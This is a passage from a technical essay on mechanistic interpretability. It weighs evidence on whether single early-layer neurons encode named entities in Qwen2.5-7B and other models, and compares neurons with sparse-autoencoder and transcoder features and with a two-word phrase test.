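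If even the boundaries of names don't carry over well from English to Chinese in a Llama model, a name's identity may not either. Alibaba trained Qwen on far more Chinese text, which may be why its neuron for Paris responds in several scripts.

### Two sets of names that would separate the readings

The first set would consist of names that share their last token. The neuron for Michael Jackson is L2-N1224, so a researcher could measure its activation for Janet, Peter and Andrew Jackson, and for an invented Jackson, in otherwise identical prompts. The neuron should be active only for Michael if it represents him. Equal activation for all the names would mean that it detects the surname. It might also respond most strongly to Michael and more weakly to the others, as a large contributor to a distributed code would.

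The second set would consist of names shared by two entities. The words that identify the entity have to come before the name, because the neuron can't use anything after it. "Tbilisi is the capital of Georgia" and "Atlanta is the capital of Georgia" are both true, and only the first word shows which Georgia is meant. An entity neuron should respond to only one of these sentences. For people with distinctive names, a researcher can invent a second entity with the same name, such as a racehorse called Barack Obama.

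For neuron L2-N10941, the possible readings make these predictions:

| Name in the text | Detects the man | Detects "Barack Obama" | Detects "Obama" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama, the president | Active | Active | Active |
| Michelle Obama | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Barack Obama, a racehorse | Inactive | Active | Active |
| The president's name in Chinese | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

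The racehorse is the hardest case because its name would make a human reader think of the president too. The two Georgias are a fairer test because neither is named after the other.

Both sets should also include ablation. If reversing L1-N12233 damages answers about the country Georgia but not the US state, the neuron gives access to one entity. If it damages both, the neuron gives access to everything called Georgia, and some later part of the model must distinguish the country from the state. Running the search separately on sentences about each would then show at which layer, if any, each has its own neuron. If that happens only around layer 6 or later, the neurons in layers 1 to 3 could still be a vocabulary of names, but not of entities.

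## Whether the finding holds in other models and against learned features

Nearly all the evidence for entity cells comes from Qwen2.5-7B. If language models in general identify entities with single neurons, the same experiments should give similar results in other models.

Yona and colleagues repeated the tests in six other models, two from the Qwen family and four from other developers. In each model, they searched for the top neurons for the same 200 entities and applied the ablation filter. They then tested injection on the neurons that passed.

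| Model | Passed ablation | Then passed injection | Same top neuron when the name is rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 of 200 | 75 of 131 (57%) | Most variants |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 123 of 200 | No count given | Most variants |
| Qwen3-8B | No count given | No count given | Often a different neuron |
| OLMo-7B | 37 of 200 | 23 of 37 (62%) | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 200 | 5 of 40 (13%) | 50% |
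| Mistral-7B | 40 of 200 | 5 of 40 (13%) | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 of 200 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 30% |

In the four models from other developers, fewer than a third as many neurons passed the ablation filter as in Qwen2.5-7B. Only 5 to 23 of the 200 entities passed both tests, compared with 75 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues seem to have injected the five highest-ranked neurons together for these counts, so a single neuron may be enough for even fewer entities.

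Yona and colleagues limit their clearest results to Qwen2.5-7B in the main text, but not in the abstract. In the abstract, they write that they studied "multiple language models" and then report localization in early layers, amnesia and successful injection without adding that the figures come from one model. They do call the effect "not universal", but the exceptions they mention are entities, not models. In the introduction, they write that they found early candidates consistently across all seven models. However, the title of their appendix on the four other families begins "Lack of Generalization", and there they describe the layer profiles as broader and deeper than in Qwen.

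### The other Qwen models

The instruction-tuned model matches the base model most closely. It has the same top neuron for 190 entities, including Obama, and 123 neurons passed the ablation filter. Neuron numbers are arbitrary, so L2-N10941 can be Obama's top neuron in both models only because the instruction-tuned model started from the base model's parameters. The match is therefore not an independent replication. It shows that instruction tuning leaves the neurons largely intact, but not that they would form again in a new training run.

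Qwen3-8B is a better test because Alibaba trained it separately. Its top neurons are again mostly in early layers, but the causal evidence is weaker. For 42 entities, compared with 79 in Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron passed the ablation filter and the model could answer a question about the entity. Injecting the right neuron still worked better than the controls, though by a smaller and less consistent margin.

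Obama's top neuron in Qwen3-8B is L0-N2883, and injecting it had only a weak effect. The ablation test with Obama as the target and Trump as the control also gave noisy results. Yona and colleagues instead show London and Paris because that pair separates more cleanly, so their example is weak evidence about the typical entity.

The London neuron is also in layer 0. "London" is probably a single token, so a neuron there can respond to it directly, much like the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT. This neuron is the most convincing example in Qwen3-8B, but the automated checks rejected all 16 layer-0 candidates in the older Qwen2.5-7B.

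When the researchers tested rewritten names in Qwen3-8B, most variants led to different neurons that they call "closely related". These are failed matches, because the claim is about single neurons. The result would be more encouraging if the neurons for a name and its variant wrote similar vectors, which would be easy to measure.

### The models from other developers

OLMo-7B has the highest rate of successful injection in the table, slightly above Qwen2.5-7B's. But reversing the target entity's neuron in OLMo also damaged the answers about the control entity. Yona and colleagues suggest these neurons may be less selective or have a broader role.

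Those two results are consistent if OLMo's neurons contribute strongly to a code shared across entities. Reversing a neuron that helps to identify several entities would harm the model's answers about all of them. Changing its activation as much as the injection test allows could still make one entity's answers much more likely.

The four ablation counts (33, 37, 40 and 40) are surprisingly close, given that the models come from different developers. Perhaps 17% to 20% of highly active neurons pass this filter whether or not they encode the entity, though only a comparison with other active neurons could confirm this. That would support the Qwen result, because 66% is far above such a background rate, but leave little evidence for entity cells in the other four models.

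The low counts may also exaggerate the difference between the families. One automated check requires the neuron to be in an early layer, and more of the other families' candidates are in deeper layers. If the researchers applied the same check to those families, some neurons may have failed because of their depth rather than because reversing them had no effect. Separate counts of failures for depth and for loss of recall would resolve this.

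The results for rewritten names are harder to interpret. All four rates are multiples of 10%, and the researchers made ten attempts per probe, so OLMo and Llama may differ by only two names. Even 30% is far above chance, though neurons that detect only a surname could account for some of the matches. Llama has the highest rate for rewritten names and is tied for the lowest on injection, while OLMo shows the reverse. If the search were finding the same kind of entity neuron in both models, the two measures would probably agree better.

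### Why Qwen2.5-7B might be different

Yona and colleagues suggest the training data could explain the difference. They note that Qwen's documentation reports the strongest performance in English and Chinese, with performance in other languages depending on the available data. But this doesn't explain why Llama and Mistral do so much worse, since the main tests ask in English about famous entities, and those models must also have seen these entities many times.

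The amount of training data about each name could still matter. OLMo's training data is public, so a researcher could count how often each of the 200 names occurs in it and check whether frequent names pass the tests more often. If they don't, the amount of data is a less likely explanation.

Differences in architecture may also explain the weaker results. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) lists 14,336 neurons per layer for Llama-3.1-8B and 12,288 for Qwen3-8B, while Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944. For each dimension of the residual stream, Qwen2.5-7B has about 5.3 neurons per layer, compared with 3.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.0 in Qwen3-8B. A model with more neurons has less need to use the same neuron for several features. This would fit the weaker results in Qwen3-8B, which are harder to attribute to training data because the same company trained both Qwen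 models. But Llama's first six layers still have about three quarters as many neurons as Qwen2.5-7B's, so the number of neurons alone probably doesn't explain a drop from 131 to 40.

The third explanation is that other models encode each entity with several neurons, which a search for the single best neuron would miss. Because the ablation test subtracts four times a neuron's normal contribution, a neuron that supplies a quarter of the signal could pass. One that supplies 5% would leave 80% of the signal intact and would probably fail. If 160 of the 200 top neurons in Llama failed for this reason, most of those 200 supply only a small part of the signal.

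Injecting five neurons together should partly make up for this, but it succeeded for only 5 of Llama's 40 entities. However, those five neurons are all in one layer, and the experiment covered only entities whose top neuron had already passed ablation, which excluded the entities with the most distributed codes.

The search may also have found the wrong neurons. With two prompts per entity and activations in half precision (16 bits), a neuron can rank first because of a chance tie. Such a neuron could be in any layer, which would help explain the broader profiles outside Qwen. Repeating the search in Llama with 20 prompts would test this and take little compute. If most of the top neurons changed, the low pass rates would be weak evidence of how Llama encodes entities.

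### The case for single neurons

If some models spread each entity over several neurons, researchers can either study those neurons directly or replace them with learned features. Arora and colleagues use experiments on Llama 3.1 to argue for studying neurons directly.

They first looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference and kept the normal activations of only the highest-ranked ones. Every other neuron received its average activation. They then measured how much of the preference survived:

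$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the selected neurons working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average value. If $m$ is 4 for $M$, 3.8 for $C$ and 0 for $\varnothing$, faithfulness is 0.95.

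About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Replacing only those 200 neurons' activations with their averages removed nearly all of the preference. Learned features from sparse autoencoders did not give noticeably smaller circuits. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because researchers treated the outputs of the whole MLP block as neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

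In the second experiment, which is closer to the question of entities, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer and selected 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially informative. These formed six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

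But none of the selected neurons is described as a neuron for Dallas. The Dallas group has two early neurons, one in layer 0 described as "primarily Houston" and one in layer 5 that responds to various places in Texas. The model seems to identify Dallas, or at least its state, from neurons that respond to several Texan places.

This is evidence against a one-to-one code in Llama, but it isn't conclusive. A language model wrote the neuron descriptions, and it might have mentioned only one city for a neuron that responds to both Houston and Dallas. A dedicated Dallas neuron could also be among the 234 that the researchers left out of their six groups. And the model's answer to a question about the state may not depend on anything that distinguishes Dallas from Houston.

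Yona and colleagues tested the same instruction-tuned Llama model, so the two studies are easy to connect. In Qwen2.5-7B, Dallas has its own top neuron, L3-N3153, which passed the ablation filter. A researcher could run the same search for Dallas in Llama and check whether it returns the neuron labelled "primarily Houston". If it does, reversing that neuron should also damage the model's answers about Houston.

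### The case for learned features

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, argue that learned features are better than neurons for studying facts. They used sparse autoencoders that Google had already trained on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each fact, they removed the most active features or the most relevant neurons and measured the relative drop in the probability of the correct answer:

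$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

Removing the selected features of the residual stream after the MLP block lowered the probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as removing the selected neurons. Removing the single most active feature lowered it by about 60%, around three times as much as removing one neuron.

They also tested how easy the units are to interpret by asking GPT-4o mini to predict each unit's activations and correlating its predictions with the real ones. The average score was about 0.6 for features and about a quarter of that for neurons. The most active neurons did better when scored one at a time but stayed below 0.4, while the most active features reached about 0.7.

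In another test, Chen and colleagues measured the average activation of features and neurons associated with five kinds of fact. They gave the model sets of 2,591 facts and varied the share that were of those five kinds from none to all. The features' average activation rose steadily with the share of relevant facts. The neurons were already active when none of the facts was relevant, and their average activation barely changed as the share rose from 60% to 100%.

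Comparing a single feature with a single neuron is less fair than it sounds. A learned feature is a direction in a vector, so removing it can change thousands of numbers at once, while removing a neuron changes one activation. The residual stream also contains everything that attention and earlier layers have added to it. Features of the MLP activations are closer to neurons, and removing them was only about 10% less effective than removing residual stream features, but each still corresponds to a pattern over many neurons. If facts are spread over neurons, as Chen and colleagues believe, removing a feature should have a larger effect than removing a neuron.

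Their method may also inflate the effect. To remove a feature, they set it to zero and replace the model's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction from the remaining features, so some of the drop may come from the replacement itself. Inserting the reconstruction without removing any feature would control for this.

Their most practical result comes from erasing information. They trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, then edited the weights to make the models forget them. After edits based on features, the models failed to reveal the facts about 80% of the time, or about 70% when the question was reworded. After edits based on neurons, the figures were 65% and 25%. The neuron edits also did more damage to unrelated knowledge. The models answered only about 20% of unrelated questions correctly after those edits, compared with 70% after the feature edits.

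All these experiments concern facts rather than names, and the neurons in the comparison are knowledge neurons, which help to produce a particular answer. The results suggest that single neurons are a poor place to look for a fact such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", but they provide little evidence about whether one neuron represents Obama.

### Learned features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons and learned features overlap much more than this debate suggests. They studied 13 publicly available sets of transcoders, which approximate MLP blocks using learned features, for models in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Many of the learned features were near-copies of single neurons.

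To compare them, they split every gated neuron into two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. Let $g$ be the dot product of the neuron's input with its gate vector and $u$ the dot product with its other reading vector. When $g$ is large, Swish hardly changes it, so the activation is approximately

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

A strongly positive activation means the input points along the sum of the two reading vectors, and a strongly negative activation means it points along their difference. These two directions are nearly perpendicular, so one neuron can respond to two unrelated things with opposite signs. For example, L2-N10941 could represent Obama with one sign and something else with the other.

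Shabalin and Piotrowski call a learned feature a neuron feature if it reads and writes in nearly the same directions as one of these units, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, with the highest share in the largest model.

They also trained transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B twice, with different random starting values. In one setting with about 256,000 features, only 20,400 had a close counterpart in the second run, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. Most of the others depended on the random start, which makes it doubtful that the model uses them. With another training method, however, about 67,000 features recurred, and only a minority of them matched neurons.

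Shabalin and Piotrowski write that the share of neuron features in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B is near zero in the early layers and rises to over half by the middle of the model, though they add in a footnote that this is not strictly true for Qwen. Their full results are more mixed. Averaged over the first half of each model's layers, neuron features make up 10% to 46% of active features, and in two of the 13 sets they are more common in the first half than in the second. These averages cover many more layers than 0 to 5, so they don't show how common neuron features are in those six layers.

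If early neurons rarely appear among the learned features, that is not good evidence against entity cells. The neurons may be more polysemantic, but the way transcoders are trained could also explain it. A transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's output on ordinary text with a limited number of features, so copying neurons that are often or strongly active reduces its error most. In a related experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained smaller MLP blocks to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. A neuron's average squared activation was the best predictor they found of whether the smaller block would learn it. A neuron that is active only when a text mentions Obama would have a very low average, so a transcoder might well leave it out.

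### A test on 1,500 phrases

The most relevant experiment for names tests whether single units in the early layers respond to particular two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski first compared neurons and learned features on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming code. In all eight models, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best learned feature. The tasks where the learned feature did better were consistently those on two-word phrases from Gurnee and colleagues' work on compound words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test of such phrases.

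They began with a billion tokens of web text and kept the phrases that occurred at least 3,000 times. From these they took the 1,500 phrases with the highest value of

$$\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the frequency of the pair and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the frequencies of the two words. The value is high when the words occur together far more often than they would by chance, as in "social security". Many names have this property, so the list probably includes quite a few, but the researchers don't report results for names separately.

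For each phrase, they collected 1,600 passages that contain it, 800 that contain only its first word, and 800 that contain only its second. They then searched layers 0 to 5, where nearly all the top neurons of Qwen2.5-7B lie, for the unit whose activation best separates passages with the phrase from the others, as measured by AUROC.

In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer. In Qwen 3 4B, it scored about 0.95. These scores are high enough to suggest that the neurons recognise the phrases. To check, the researchers took the best neuron for each phrase and found the passage of ordinary web text that activated it most strongly. If the neuron is dedicated to the phrase, the passage should contain that phrase.

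| Units in layers 0 to 5 | Strongest passage contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, learned features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, learned features | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

Hardly any of the selected neurons in the two smaller models respond most strongly to their phrase, although they do distinguish, for example, "social security" from "social" and "security" alone. This agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia, and extends it to a much larger set of phrases and to modern gated models.

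Small groups of neurons did far better. Eight neurons from one layer scored at least 0.98 in both models, about as well as a single learned feature. Patterns across several neurons in the early layers evidently carry information about which phrase those layers have just processed.

The learned features' advantage depends heavily on how researchers train them. The 21.7% for Qwen comes from a transcoder with an extra training objective that requires small subsets of its features to also work on their own. A standard transcoder had similar AUROC scores, but its features matched their phrases in only 2.6% of cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the gap more to the training method than to the quality of the features, and aren't sure that the original model represents these phrases as units. A transcoder might create a feature for "social security" because that helps it reproduce the MLP's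 output, even if the model has no corresponding unit.

### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, so unlike most language models, it uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Each layer has a shared group of 2,112 neurons and 128 groups called routed experts, with 704 neurons each. For each token, a small component called the router activates only eight of the routed experts.

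The routed neurons matched their phrases in 20.1% of cases. The rate was 0.9% in a second set of results, presumably for the shared neurons. Each layer has 90,112 routed neurons, compared with 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B, so the model can give many more phrases their own neuron. Routing may also help directly, because a neuron is active only for tokens that the router sends to its expert, and unrelated phrases that would otherwise activate it may go to other experts.

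The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because the mixture-of-experts model differs from the others in both respects. It does suggest that models can have dedicated neurons for short sequences without a special activation function like the one Elhage and colleagues used. Yona and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts models, but if the number of neurons is what matters, entity cells should be more common in those models than in Llama or Mistral.

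### How far the phrase test applies to names in Qwen2.5-7B

The phrase test covers the right layers in a related model, and its result makes dedicated neurons for two-word names less likely. But Qwen2.5-7B could still have them. It has almost twice as many neurons per layer as Qwen 3 4B, although still far fewer than the mixture-of-experts model. It also belongs to an earlier generation, and the evidence for entity cells was already weaker in Qwen3-8B. One would therefore expect a low rate in Qwen 3 4B even if Qwen2.5-7B does have such neurons.

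The phrase test could also miss dedicated neurons. The researchers' general procedure ranks units by the difference in their average activation with and without the phrase, so a polysemantic neuron with large activations can outrank a dedicated one with smaller activations. The test shows that the neurons it selected aren't dedicated, but a dedicated one could have ranked second. The search for entity cells normalises each neuron's activation first, which reduces this problem.

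More than half of the names in PopQA-200 are single words, to which the phrase test doesn't apply. A neuron can identify "Japan" by detecting one token, as long as the tokenizer doesn't split it. If single neurons find it harder to recognise combinations, longer names should pass the ablation filter less often. Among the people and places in Yona and colleagues' list, they do:

| Names of people and places | Passed ablation |
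|---|---|
| One word | 56 of 79 (71%) |
| Two or more words | 26 of 51 (51%) |

The difference is in the direction expected from the phrase test, but half of the longer names still pass. This is compatible with a match rate near zero because the ablation filter requires a neuron to matter for answers about its entity, but doesn't require the entity to activate the neuron more than anything else does.

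A researcher could settle this for Obama by running Qwen2.5-7B on a large sample of web text and collecting the passages where L2-N10941 activates most strongly with the same sign as at his name. If those passages are mostly about Obama, the neuron is far more specific than the ones selected in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. If they are about unrelated things, it is a polysemantic neuron that contributes a lot to his name. Running the same check on all 131 neurons that passed the ablation filter would give a match rate to compare with the 0.6% for neurons in Qwen 3 4B.
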